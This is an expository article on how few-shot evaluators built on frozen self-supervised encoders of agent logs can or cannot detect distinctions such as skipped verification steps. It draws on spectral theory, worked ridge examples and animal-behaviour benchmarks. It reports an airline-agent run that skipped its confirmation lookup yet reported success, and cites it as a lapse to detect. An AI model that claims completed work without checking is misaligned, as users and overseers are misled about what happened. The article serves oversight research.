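# What few-shot evaluators can and cannot distinguish when they read embeddings learned from unlabelled behaviour logs

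## How an evaluator is built from a frozen encoder and a few expert labels

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. Each execution of a task, called a run, leaves a log of the actions, observations and text, and sometimes of the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. An evaluator judges from this log how the agent behaved. Experts can do this by reading the logs, but real deployments can produce thousands a day, and Sharma, Barke and Zorn note in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) that manual review at that scale is infeasible.

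A few-shot evaluator starts with an encoder, a model that turns all or part of a log into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder first learns from a large stock of unlabelled logs. Experts then label a handful of runs, perhaps one to a few dozen of each class, and a small classifier called the head learns to predict those labels from the embeddings. This saves scarce expert time by drawing on plentiful unlabelled logs. Unlike a language-model judge, which is a second language model asked for a verdict on each log, the head receives only the embedding. It can therefore use only the distinctions that the embedding preserves, and with so few labels it can learn only the ones that stand out.

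Sharma and colleagues describe a run from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, in which an airline customer with seven reservations asks the agent to cancel two that clash with others. The agent cancels both and reports success. It never looks the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations, although the plan that their checking tool derived from the task includes that step. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the database ended in the right state. A hypothetical second run that differed only by including the lookups would have nearly identical text. A reviewer may still care a great deal about the difference, because tool calls can fail silently and an agent that habitually skips the check may eventually report a cancellation that never happened.

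People who evaluate agents already have names for such lapses. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state while violating mandatory constraints. A rubric in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers the "Unverified Claim", where an agent declares a task done without running an available check, though it applies only when the benchmark has rejected the result. Whether the airline lookup was mandatory is debatable, since it came from a predicted plan, so a builder would want an expert's label on that question.

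### From logs to scores

The builder starts by collecting logs, which are rarely in short supply. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used public collections of 80,036 and 67,074 coding runs. Those logs record whether each run passed or failed, which is different from an expert's opinion of how the agent worked.

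The builder next pretrains the encoder through self-supervision, using targets that the logs themselves supply, such as a hidden passage or the next step. The builder then freezes the encoder's weights and trains only the head, because a dozen labels would be far too few to retrain a large model safely. Freezing also means that each embedding needs computing only once and can be reused by any number of heads. *OmniRAS* (2026), which tests encoders of surgical video, stores the encoder's output for each operation before training a head, and concludes that anything the head recovers must already have been accessible in the representation.

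A log usually yields many vectors, one for each step or word, but the head takes a single vector for the whole run. The simplest way to produce it is mean pooling, which averages the vectors. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) embeds each action and each observation as a vector of 3,072 numbers and, in its simplest set-up, averages them all into one vector of the same length.

Most heads then compute a weighted sum, s = w·z + b, where z is the embedding, w a list of weights and b a constant. Logistic regression converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and finds the weights that make the experts' labels most probable. Ridge regression fits the labels as numbers by least squares, with a penalty on large weights. Some constraint of this kind is essential because, with 3,072 coordinates and eight labelled runs, many different weightings fit the labels perfectly, and most of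 them predict new runs poorly. A nearest-class-mean head doesn't fit weights directly, but averages the embeddings of each class and assigns a new run to the class with the closer average. With straight-line distance this is still a linear head, because the difference between the two squared distances is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. A small neural network can draw curved boundaries but has more parameters to fit.

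Simple heads are often competitive with more complex ones. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted several kinds of head to the activations of small frozen language models, typically with fewer than 100 examples per score. Mean pooling with logistic regression performed best when they compared the options on one quality of mathematical answers. Their labels came from a larger language model, so the heads learned to imitate that model's judgments rather than an expert's.

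Once fitted, the head scores every new run that passes through the same encoder. In *MCAIR* (2026), scoring took 0.12 to 0.18 milliseconds once the activations were available, compared with one to three seconds for a call to a language-model judge.

The closest published match to the whole pipeline is *MABe22*, a biology study by Sun, Marks and colleagues (2023). They trained encoders on recordings of mice, beetles and flies, kept the evaluation tasks hidden during training, and then fitted ridge heads, some of them to experts' annotations of behaviour such as chasing and huddling. The study did not involve software agents, and its labels were not scarce. Gill and colleagues fit heads to a few agent runs per task, but they use a ready-made text encoder and take their labels from benchmark outcomes. No published study seems to combine pretraining on unlabelled agent logs with a few expert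 labels, so evidence about the design has to come from studies that each share part of it.

### What the encoder learns to predict

Three kinds of pretraining objective are most common. One is masked reconstruction, in which the training procedure hides parts of the recording and the encoder learns to fill them in from the rest. The video versions that Sun and colleagues describe hide about 90 percent of the recording. In the airline log, the procedure might hide a lookup call and reward the encoder for inferring from the surrounding steps that a lookup was there.

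In forecasting, the encoder sees only the run so far and predicts the next step, as language models do with words. After the cancellations, the next step is a lookup in one airline run and a message to the customer in the other, so the difference affects the training objective at that point. It may not affect it later, because both runs end with the same closing message, and an encoder can predict that message equally well whether or not it has retained information about the lookup.

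In contrastive learning, the builder chooses which excerpts belong together, such as two from the same run. Training pulls the embeddings of paired excerpts towards each other and pushes those of unrelated excerpts apart. BYOL, a related method, omits the pushing. In both, the encoder learns to ignore whatever differs between paired excerpts, so the choice of pairs matters a great deal. When Sun and colleagues used BYOL on animals, adding more excerpts per recording did not bring the steady gains seen with human video. They suspect that the animals change activity so quickly that excerpts from the same recording often show different actions. If so, training would have made the encoder less sensitive to the differences between actions that the annotators wanted to see.

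None of these training objectives refers to the expert's question. An encoder may represent a skipped check clearly, but only if information about the check helped with the training task.

### Four causes of a low score

The mouse experiments in *MABe22* show that one encoder can work well for some labels and poorly for others. Linear heads on a single masked encoder separated mouse strains perfectly and distinguished lights-on from lights-off with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is perfect), but scored only 0.23 on the experts' behaviour labels. A score that low has at least four possible causes, which need different fixes.

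The distinction may be absent from the log. If the airline stores only the chat with the customer and not the tool calls, the skipping run and the checking run produce identical records, and no encoder can tell them apart. Information was probably lost in a similar way in the mouse data. Sun and colleagues compared methods that used video with the best method that used only tracked body points from the same clips. The video methods scored 0.98 or better on strain, while the body-point method scored 0.72. They attributed the gap to visual detail that is lost when video is reduced to points, but the encoders also differed, so the lost detail may not explain the whole gap.

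The encoder may have discarded a difference that experts draw, leaving no usable trace of it in the embedding. This is called a collapsed distinction. Averaging can cause it. Suppose an agent looks up the two reservations just before cancelling them instead of just after. If the encoder embeds each action separately, the average over actions is exactly the same for this run as for the checking run, and no head of any size can separate the two averages. Only the text that the lookups returned could still differ.

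An embedding can also contain the relevant information in a form that no linear head can use. Suppose one coordinate records whether the agent changed a booking and another whether it finished with a lookup, and suppose the experts object both to changes without a lookup and to pointless lookups without a change. The good runs then have both features or neither, so no threshold on a weighted sum of the two coordinates separates them from the bad runs, although a small neural network could.

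Finally, the distinction may be linearly available, meaning that a weighted sum can separate the classes on runs not used for fitting, but still be too faint to find with few labels. Two lookup calls are a small part of a long log, and surface features such as the customer's wording, the route and the length of the conversation vary much more from run to run. These features can change without affecting what the expert is judging. Among six labelled runs, some of them will match the labels by chance, and the head cannot distinguish those matches from the check.

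Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, measured something close to this split on 169 image encoders. Their "usability" error is the error added by using self-supervised embeddings, even with unlimited labels. It includes both collapsed distinctions and those that need a curved boundary, because a linear head fails on both. Their "probe generalization" error is the error added by fitting the head to a finite sample, and faint distinctions contribute to it. Two other terms cover the limits of the architecture and of the pretraining data, and their main analysis assumes that the input always contains the answer. With all the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one encoder reached 76 percent accuracy and another reached 74. With three labelled images per class, the first fell to 37 percent and the second to 63,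 so choosing by the usual full-label test would have meant using the worse encoder for few-shot work. In the best recent encoders they examined, the finite-sample error was the largest of the four, though photographs are very different from agent logs.

If an expert cannot tell the runs apart from the stored log, the log lacks the information needed. Otherwise, a builder can train heads on thousands of labels to find the cause. If a linear head succeeds, the distinction was faint in the embeddings. If only a neural network succeeds, the distinction needed a curved boundary. If both fail, the encoder has probably lost the distinction, though a larger head might still find it. However, few-shot evaluators are built because thousands of labels are not available. A builder could create some by deleting the lookups from logs of runs that did check, but these edits may leave marks that a genuine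 skipped check would not.

### What a score is worth

AUROC, one of two measures that recur in this field, is the probability that the head scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a failed run, above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance, and can be calculated without choosing a cut-off between "flag" and "pass".

Macro F1 needs a cut-off. For each class, precision (P) is the share of the head's assignments to that class that are right, and recall (R) is the share of true members that it finds. F1 balances them as 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the plain average over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 5 runs in 100 skipped the check. A head that flags nothing is right 95 percent of the time, but its F1 is 0.97 on the sound runs and zero on the skipping ones, for a macro F1 of 0.49. A head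 that flags ten runs and catches four of the five is right only 93 percent of the time but has a macro F1 of 0.75. Weighting the average by class size, as Li and colleagues do, makes a rare class count for little, and the head that flags nothing would score 0.93. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, reports macro F1 for its language-model judges.

An evaluator that should notice skipped checks has to beat chance among runs of the same task, and an AUROC pooled across tasks gives almost no information about whether it does. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a small example in which one agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns each attempt its task's failure rate, without using any information from the run, reaches an AUROC of 0.900. The ten failures and ten successes form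 100 pairs, and the predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on the 18 in which both runs come from the same task, and gets one wrong. Within either task its AUROC is exactly 0.5. On the collection of 80,036 runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within task.

A content-blind baseline is a rule that uses only facts about a log's shape, such as length or position, and never reads what happened. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied methods that name the step at which a failed run went wrong. On three sets of customer-service runs, the rule "always name the last step" was right 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time, largely because most of those agents had given up and the labelling convention places the error at the step where an agent gives up. On the 88 percent set, a method based on the agent's activations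 was right 53 percent of the time, 35 points below the rule. Naagarajan and Streif therefore report each method's gain over the best such rule. They choose the rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other, so that the baseline gets no unfair advantage.

Length needs the same care, because longer runs can be either better or worse. Earlier work found that failed runs are longer. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents on the 416 tasks that some of them solved and others did not, and finds that successful runs are longer when the task is held fixed. A baseline that assumed longer runs are worse would therefore be too easy to beat. For the airline pair, a fair baseline is a predictor that uses only the number of steps and is fitted to the same labelled runs as the head, because an agent that skips its lookups leaves a shorter log.

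## Why a pretraining objective hides some distinctions, with a worked example

The choice of pairs largely determines what information a contrastive encoder keeps. Suppose a builder pairs the first half of each airline run with its second half. The customer and the route appear in both halves, so recording them helps make the two embeddings similar. Whether the run includes lookups to confirm the cancellations is visible only in the second half. If nothing in the first half predicts this, recording it can only make the embeddings less similar, so training favours leaving it out.

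Embeddings trained on pairs of random excerpts are more likely to preserve the lookups, because sometimes both excerpts include the end of the run. A distinction can therefore be more or less stable across pairs, and this stability largely determines whether the embedding keeps it.

### The spectral account

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) made this precise by treating the training pairs as a graph. The paper used altered copies of photographs, but the argument carries over to excerpts of runs. Every possible excerpt x is a point in the graph. The link between excerpts x and x′ has weight w(x, x′), the probability of drawing that pair from a single run, and w(x) is the total weight of the links at x. Dividing each w(x, x′) by √(w(x)·w(x′)) gives a symmetric table, the normalised adjacency matrix.

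Their loss for an encoder f is

L(f) = −2·mean[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + mean[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x and x⁺ come from the same run and x⁻ comes from an independently drawn one. The first term rewards agreement within a pair, and the second keeps unrelated embeddings close to right angles. Multiplying out the squares shows that, apart from a constant, this loss is the squared error of approximating the table by products of embeddings. A classical theorem on matrix approximation then gives the best embedding with k coordinates. It consists of the table's k leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation and an adjustment for how often each excerpt occurs.

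An eigenvector of this table assigns a number to every excerpt, so it is a feature of excerpts, which is why it is also called an eigenfunction. Its eigenvalue measures how well the feature agrees across a pair. An eigenvalue of 1 means that both excerpts always get the same number, and 0 means that the number for one excerpt doesn't help predict the number for the other.

In the airline logs, a feature such as the route might show up in every excerpt and have an eigenvalue of 1. For the check, suppose a random excerpt has probability q of showing whether the agent checked, and let the feature be +1 for a visible check, −1 for a visible omission and 0 when the excerpt misses that part of the run. If one excerpt shows a check, its partner shows it too with probability q and otherwise scores 0, so the partner's expected score is q, which is the eigenvalue. The k coordinates go to the features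 with the largest eigenvalues, and a log has many features that persist throughout, such as the customer's writing style, the set of tools and the airline's policy text. If there are enough of these to fill all k coordinates, the embedding leaves out the check.

A linear head's score is a weighted sum of the features the encoder kept. If the label is uncorrelated with all of them, no choice of weights will help, however many labels the experts supply. A nonlinear head may still succeed if the label is a combination of those features. Suppose two features are independent, show up in excerpts independently, and each have an eigenvalue of 0.9. Their product has an eigenvalue of 0.81, so it can fall below the cut while both features stay above it. A small neural network could then compute the product from the two features.

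HaoChen and colleagues also prove that when k is at least twice the number of classes, the error of the best linear head is at most of the order of α/ρ². α is the error rate of the best guess at the label from a single view, and ρ describes how much link weight must be cut to divide the graph into k/2 pieces. For photographs α is tiny, since a crop of a husky is almost never mistaken for a crop of a cat. For the check α is (1 − q)/2, because an excerpt that misses the end of the run gives only even odds of guessing the label. If one excerpt in thirty shows the evidence, α is 0.48, and since ρ cannot exceed 1, the bound is useless. The theorem explains why contrastive encoders do well at identifying the subject of a photograph, but it provides no useful guarantee for a brief event in a long log.

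### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, extend the spectral account beyond contrastive learning. Their encoder learns from the association between an input and a "context", which can be another excerpt, a masked copy or a human label. They show that many popular methods train the encoder to approximate the leading functions of the operator that links input to context. A larger model gets closer to those functions, but once it is close, further growth brings little. If the lookups fall outside the leading functions, a bigger encoder trained on the same pairs won't recover them, and the builder has to change the pairs. Zhai and colleagues find that a useful context is moderately associated with the input. The encoder learns nothing from a context that is identical to the input or unrelated to it.

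*Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a particular label survives in an embedding. It codes the label as +1 or −1 and writes η(x) for the label's average given the input x, which is the best possible guess. It defines B as the average square of the part of η that a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates can reproduce. B is 1 when a linear head can recover the label perfectly and 0 when it can recover nothing. For an idealised two-view objective, the paper proves that B equals the overlap between η and the r most stable features, where r is the number of coordinates. In the airline example, η is the check feature itself, so for single excerpts B is q if that feature is among the r most stable and 0 if it is not.

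They tested this on CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Some attributes reached a B near 1 with a moderate number of coordinates, but the average over all 40 was lower. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, they estimated the stable features from unlabelled pairs and used them to reconstruct each attribute's B. The median gap between the reconstructed and directly measured values was below 0.05. This is good evidence, at least in photographs, that a distinction's stability across views determines whether it survives pretraining. The theory assumes perfect training and equally common classes, and the second assumption may fail here because skipped checks may be rare.

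### Class collapse and feature suppression

The spectral account describes the best encoder for unlimited data. With a finite number of logs, many encoders can reach the same minimum of the loss, and training ends up at one of them. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, argue that it matters a great deal which encoder training reaches. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards simple solutions, such as those with small weights. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

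The worked example uses a linear encoder on artificial data in which each example combines a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature (such as a grass background) and noise. When the embedding has too few coordinates for all the features, at least one encoder with the lowest possible loss still keeps the class feature. But the lowest-loss encoder with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most, and if the class feature is not among them, its weight is exactly zero. Losing relevant features to others that make examples easy to tell apart is called feature suppression.

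Neural networks show the same pattern. Xue and colleagues added random bits to each image and kept the bits the same in both views, so an encoder could match the views from the bits alone. With two such bits on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a narrow network's embedding gave 34 percent accuracy on the finer set of labels, and a network 32 times as wide gave 77 percent. Xue and colleagues also prove that suppression can persist at any embedding size if the irrelevant features are nearly unique to each example and the views disturb the class feature but leave the irrelevant ones intact. Agent logs are full of such features. A reservation code or a customer's name identifies the run almost perfectly, so an encoder can match excerpts by it using little other information. Replacing these identifiers with fresh random ones in each excerpt would remove the shortcut.

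Class collapse arises when pretraining uses labels. Supervised contrastive learning pulls together all examples with the same label, so differences within a class can disappear. A builder with tens of thousands of logs marked pass or fail might pretrain on those marks. Training would then pull the passing run with the lookups towards the passing run without them, which could erase the difference the expert cares about.

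Here too, Xue and colleagues find that minimizing the loss does not by itself make an encoder lose the subclasses. In their linear model, some lowest-loss encoders keep the subclasses, but the one with the smallest weights loses them. When they trained a network on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell. Accuracy on the finer classes was 26 percent with training on the broad classes alone and 41 percent when they added the unsupervised loss. They conjecture that simplicity bias causes the unlearning. Their theorems cover the smallest-weight solution, and whether gradient descent reaches that solution in problems of this kind is still open.

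*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a study of leukaemia diagnosis, defines feature suppression relative to a chosen family of target features. For an evaluator, that family is the questions the experts intend to ask, and a builder should write them down before choosing the pairs.

### Masked and forecasting objectives

Masked reconstruction doesn't train on matched pairs, but it also favours some features over others. If the loss is squared error, the encoder reduces it most by capturing whatever accounts for most of the variation in the input. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) shows that in photographs, the components with the most variance, which matter most for reconstruction, are poor for recognising objects, while the low-variance components remain informative. An encoder trained to reconstruct therefore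 learns the useful components last, and only if training continues long enough.

More unlabelled data may not fix this. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) exactly solved linear versions of reconstruction and joint embedding, which aligns two views of an input. Their inputs combined useful features with irrelevant noise. Supervised learning ignores the noise if it gets enough examples, but the other two methods do so only if the alterations that produce the views vary the irrelevant features strongly enough. Joint embedding needs less of this variation than reconstruction when the irrelevant features are large, and more when they are small. In a customer-service log, the wording and the route are large irrelevant features, which favours joint embedding with views that paraphrase the messages and swap the cities. The alterations must not change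 the tool calls, or the encoder will learn to ignore those too.

Forecasting is more selective than reconstruction, because a feature helps only if it predicts what comes next. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a method that forecasts embeddings instead of raw input, likens reconstruction to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. It likens forecasting in embedding space to canonical correlation analysis, which keeps what the past and the future share. In its experiment with a large, irrelevant source of noise, the reconstruction baseline failed because it modelled the noise. The paper concludes that a forecaster of embeddings ignores such noise whatever its size. That is plausible for noise that changes unpredictably, but the topic of a log persists from the first message to the last and predicts much of the text, so keeping it helps a forecaster.

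Knowing whether an agent skips the check, by contrast, barely improves a forecaster's predictions. A language model's error is measured in bits of surprise, so a log of 5,000 words at half a bit per word has a total error of 2,500 bits. Knowing the answer to a yes-or-no question in advance can reduce that total by at most one bit on average, and by at most 0.29 bits if only 5 percent of agents skip the check. A large encoder may still learn the distinction, since even a small reduction lowers the loss, but the pretraining objective does not reward making it prominent.

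### A worked example

A faint distinction can defeat a few-shot head even when the encoder has kept it perfectly. Suppose each run has a topic T, which is +1 for cancellations and −1 for seat changes, and an expert label E, which is +1 if the agent checked its work and −1 if it did not. The two are independent and equally balanced. The encoder maps each run to the vector

z = (3T, 0.1E).

Two runs that differ only in topic lie 6 apart, and two that differ only in the check lie 0.2 apart. Topic accounts for 900 times as much variance as the check.

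Proportions like these follow from the spectral account, in which a single excerpt's check coordinate is E if the evidence is visible and 0 otherwise, while its topic coordinate is always T. Averaging over a run's excerpts gives (T, qE), where q is the fraction that show the evidence. If one excerpt in thirty shows it, and the embedding has room for the feature, the average is (T, E/30), which is the vector above divided by three.

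The builder fits a ridge head with a penalty of 1 and no constant term to n labelled runs. It chooses the weights w₁ and w₂ that minimise

Σ(E − 3w₁T − 0.1w₂E)² + w₁² + w₂²,

where the sum runs over the labelled runs. Let r be the correlation between topic and label in the sample, meaning the average of T times E. In the long run it is zero, but in a sample of n runs its typical size is 1/√n. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

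(9n + 1)w₁ + 0.3nr·w₂ = 3nr,

0.3nr·w₁ + (0.01n + 1)w₂ = 0.1n.

With ten labelled runs, r is about 0.316 and the equations become

91w₁ + 0.949w₂ = 9.49,

0.949w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 1.

The solution is w₁ = 0.096 and w₂ = 0.83. Multiplying these weights by the coordinates gives a prediction of 0.29T + 0.08E. The topic term is always larger in magnitude, so the sign of the prediction follows the topic. On new runs, where topic is unrelated to the label, the head is right 50 percent of the time.

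With 100 labelled runs, r is 0.1 and the equations are

901w₁ + 3w₂ = 30,

3w₁ + 2w₂ = 10.

Now w₁ = 0.017 and w₂ = 4.97, and the prediction is 0.05T + 0.50E. Its sign always matches the sign of E, and accuracy on new runs is 100 percent. If r keeps its typical size, the prediction's sign starts to follow E at 23 labels.

The penalty explains most of the difference. To reproduce the label from the small coordinate alone, the head needs w₂ = 10, which adds a penalty of 100. With ten labelled runs, this is worse than predicting zero for every run, which gives a total squared error of only 10. With a hundred runs that error is 100, and a large weight on the small coordinate starts to reduce the sum of error and penalty. Using topic adds little penalty, since a weight of one third gives a full-sized prediction. Fitting the head therefore favours small weights, as Xue and colleagues found that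 training does, and the head is fitted to an embedding in which training has already made the check small.

The result depends on which ten runs are sampled. In about a quarter of samples, topic and label are exactly uncorrelated and the head works perfectly. In the rest, the head follows the topic or its opposite. Accuracy averaged over many samples is about 62 percent, but no individual head scores close to that. A builder who tried only one sample could conclude that the method works or that it is useless.

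If topic is the only nuisance, the builder can remove the effect of chance by using four labelled runs, one for each combination of topic and label. Then r is zero and the prediction is 0.04E, which is small but always has the right sign. Subtracting the embeddings of two runs with the same topic has a similar effect. But real logs have many surface features, and nobody can balance them all in a sample of ten. With a hundred independent yes-or-no features, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one agrees with the labels, or disagrees with them, on nine or more of the ten runs.

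A nearest-class-mean head does much worse here. It has no penalty for additional labels to overcome, but it measures distance in the raw coordinates, so any chance difference in average topic between the classes outweighs the difference in E. At the same typical correlation, it needs more than 810,000 labels before its sign follows the check.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, relate few-shot error to two quantities, the variation within classes along the line between the class means and the total variation within classes. If the means are known exactly, only variation along that line causes mistakes, and the example has none. With few labels, the head must estimate the means, so total variation matters too. In the example, the within-class variance summed over the two classes is 450 times the squared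 distance between the means. Across many image encoders, they found that self-supervised training sharply reduced variation along the line while total variation stayed large, and they take this as the reason few-shot heads do well. The toy embedding shows the same pattern in an extreme form, but its few-shot heads fail, so low variation along the line is not enough by itself.

### Whitening and its cost

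Whitening rescales an embedding so that it has the same variance in every direction. It needs no labels, so a builder can compute the scaling from the whole stock of unlabelled logs. In the example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns (3T, 0.1E) into (T, E). The ridge equations for ten labelled runs are then

11w₁ + 3.16w₂ = 3.16,

3.16w₁ + 11w₂ = 10,

and the prediction is 0.03T + 0.90E. The head is right on every new run. It would fail only in a sample where topic and label matched on all ten runs or were opposite on all ten, which happens about twice in a thousand samples.

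Whitening adds no information. HaoChen and colleagues prove that an invertible rescaling of this kind does not change the accuracy of the best possible linear head. Whitening changes only which heads can be expressed with small weights, and so which ones can be learned from a few labels.

In the toy embedding, every direction other than the label's is topic. A real embedding may have thousands of directions, and many of those with little variance contain nothing useful, but whitening enlarges them too. Suppose a set of runs all share one topic, and their embedding has 3,072 coordinates, of which one is 0.1E and the other 3,071 are independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. A nearest-class-mean head fitted to ten runs, five of each class, is right practically every time because the noise is negligible next to the label. After whitening, each noise coordinate varies as much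 as the label does. With only ten runs, the class means differ slightly by chance in every noise coordinate, and together these differences outweigh the real one. Accuracy falls to about 52 percent, and a hundred labelled runs raise it only to 57.

A common compromise is to keep only the leading directions and whiten those. With the label and 19 noise directions, the same ten runs give about 76 percent. In the CelebA experiments, Luthra and Bryant's team similarly kept the most stable directions before whitening. If the check has less variance than the features that are kept, this step deletes it. Adding a constant to each variance before dividing is gentler, since it enlarges the low-variance directions without making them fully equal to the rest.

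More generally, *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia and Duckworth, 2020) shows that whitening training data can reduce generalisation or prevent it entirely. The proof covers models with a fully connected first layer, of which a linear head is the simplest case. These models can generalise only from the products between pairs of examples, and whitening removes information from those products. In the extreme case, a builder has more coordinates than runs and computes the scaling from those runs alone, which makes every run equally unlike every other. Computing the scaling from the unlabelled logs avoids that extreme but does not avoid the noise.

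### Splitting the error

The toy head at ten labels and a head on a collapsed embedding both score 50 percent. The quantity B helps to tell the two cases apart. Recall that η is the best guess at the label from the log. Call its average square N. Let C be the corresponding figure for the best guess from the embedding alone, using a head of any shape, and B the figure for the best linear head. Each step can only lose something, so

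1 ≥ N ≥ C ≥ B.

The gap 1 − N measures what the log never recorded, N − C measures what the encoder lost, and C − B measures what the embedding contains but a linear head cannot use. Any remaining error comes from having too few labels.

For the toy embedding, all four numbers are 1 before and after whitening, so the failure at ten labels is due entirely to having too few labels. When the encoder has dropped a check completely, N is 1 and both C and B are 0. In the earlier example of experts who object both to unchecked changes and to pointless lookups, C is 1 and B is 0.

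In the whitened case, Luthra and Bryant's team prove a limit on the error of a nearest-class-mean head with m labels per class and r coordinates:

error ≤ (1 − B) + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB).

The first term remains however many labels the experts provide, while the other two shrink as m grows. For the whitened toy embedding with five labels per class, the upper limit on the error is 0.2. With 3,072 coordinates and a perfectly preserved label, the limit doesn't drop below one half until there are more than 6,000 labels per class. The errors measured on CelebA always stayed below the limit, but the r/m term shows why a few dozen labelled runs may be too few to recover a label that survives in a very wide embedding.

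Dubois and colleagues estimate their four error terms from four error rates, each of which adds one handicap to the one before:

- a network of the same architecture trained directly on the labels
- a linear head on the frozen self-supervised encoder, scored on the data used to fit it
- the same kind of head, scored on examples held out from its own training but seen by the encoder
- the head scored on examples that neither it nor the encoder has seen

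The first rate reflects the architecture, and the next three steps reflect usability, the finite set of labels and the finite pretraining data. The usability step corresponds to N − C and C − B together.

Among the image encoders Dubois and colleagues studied, those trained to reconstruct the input had higher usability errors than contrastive ones. They suggest that reconstruction preserves the information but doesn't arrange it in a form a linear head can use. The loss would then be in C − B rather than N − C, and a larger head might recover the information but would need more labels.

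Embeddings with more coordinates had lower usability error but made heads harder to fit from few examples, so width affects the two main errors in opposite ways. For one encoder, cutting the embedding from 1,536 coordinates to 384 barely changed accuracy with all the labels, from 77.3 to 77.0 percent, but raised accuracy with three labels per class from 49.6 to 57.9 percent. Xue and colleagues recommend larger embeddings to counter feature suppression. Both findings can hold, because extra width makes room for faint features during pretraining but allows more chance correlations when the head is fitted. A builder can pretrain a wide embedding and narrow it before fitting the head, provided that the narrowing does not discard the check.

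## Encoders of animal and human movement against a summary that needs no training

Researchers who study movement have already built and tested the full design on the behaviour of mice, flies and people rather than software agents. Tracking software finds keypoints on each body, such as the nose, neck and base of the tail, in every frame of video, and the log is their coordinates over time. Labelling video frame by frame takes an expert a long time, so biologists have the same reason to use few labels as people who evaluate agents.

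The MABe22 benchmark, which Sun and colleagues built to compare such encoders, has 72 hidden tasks (8 for mice, 14 for beetles and 50 for flies). For tracked keypoints, a competitor submits one vector per frame, with 128 numbers for mice and 256 for flies. Laboratory animals suit this comparison because the background is plain and never changes. In video of people, the setting often reveals the action, so an encoder can score well without following the movement.

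Most of the 72 tasks concern experimental conditions, such as the strain of the mice or which fly neurons the experimenters had activated. An older dataset, CalMS21, is closer to what an evaluator does. Human annotators watched recordings of pairs of mice and marked the frames in which one mouse attacked, investigated or mounted the other.

### The encoders

*Relax, it doesn't matter how you get there* (Azabou, Mendelson and colleagues, 2023) introduced BAMS, an encoder that learns by forecasting. Nobody can predict exactly when a mouse will turn its head more than a fraction of a second ahead, and an exact forecast counts as wrong if it has the right movement at slightly the wrong time. BAMS therefore predicts a histogram of how often each speed will occur over the next second. When Azabou and colleagues replaced the histogram with an exact forecast, the average F1 for strain and lighting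 fell from 80 to 68 (F1 is multiplied by 100 throughout this section), while the average for moment-to-moment behaviours hardly changed.

BAMS has two encoders, each with its own embedding. The short-term encoder covers about the last two seconds and learns to match its embeddings of nearby moments. The long-term encoder covers about the last 40 seconds and learns to match its embeddings of any two moments in the same recording. According to the spectral account, the long-term embedding should favour whatever stays constant throughout a recording, and the results fit. A linear head on the long-term embedding scored 86.5 on strain, against 61.3 for the short-term one. On whether mice were close together, which changes from moment to moment, the short-term embedding scored 66.6, against 62.0 for the long-term one. The encoders also cover different lengths of time, so the choice of which moments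 to match may not explain the whole difference.

Stoffl, d'Ascoli and Bonnetto (2024), in *Elucidating the Hierarchical Nature of Behavior with Masked Autoencoders*, introduced hBehaveMAE, which learns by reconstructing masked input at several levels. Its lower levels represent fine movements best, and its higher levels capture longer actions and activities. They also created two benchmarks. Shot7M2 is a simulated basketball player, and hBABEL contains recordings of real people labelled with their actions.

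Developers mostly compare a new encoder with earlier encoders. Azabou and colleagues compared BAMS with principal component analysis, which alone is a weak baseline. On strain, BAMS scored 88.2 and principal component analysis scored 51.6. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (Chen, 2026) compares seven encoders with a stronger untrained summary of the same keypoints on five benchmarks.

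### How the summary works

The summary first records the position and velocity of every keypoint along axes centred on each animal's body and aligned with the direction it faces.

A small example shows why this helps a linear head. Suppose the label is whether a second mouse is one body length in front of the first or one body length behind it, and the first mouse is equally likely to face any direction. In camera coordinates, "in front" means to the right when the first mouse faces right and to the left when it faces left. Averaged over all headings, the second mouse's position relative to the first is zero in both classes. Adding the heading as two more coordinates doesn't help, because its average is also zero in both. A ridge head fitted to plenty of data would give every coordinate a weight of zero, and any other weighted sum would have an AUROC of 0.5. A small neural network could recover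 the label by multiplying position by heading. In the first mouse's own frame, the second mouse is at +1 or −1 on one axis, so a linear head needs only a single weight.

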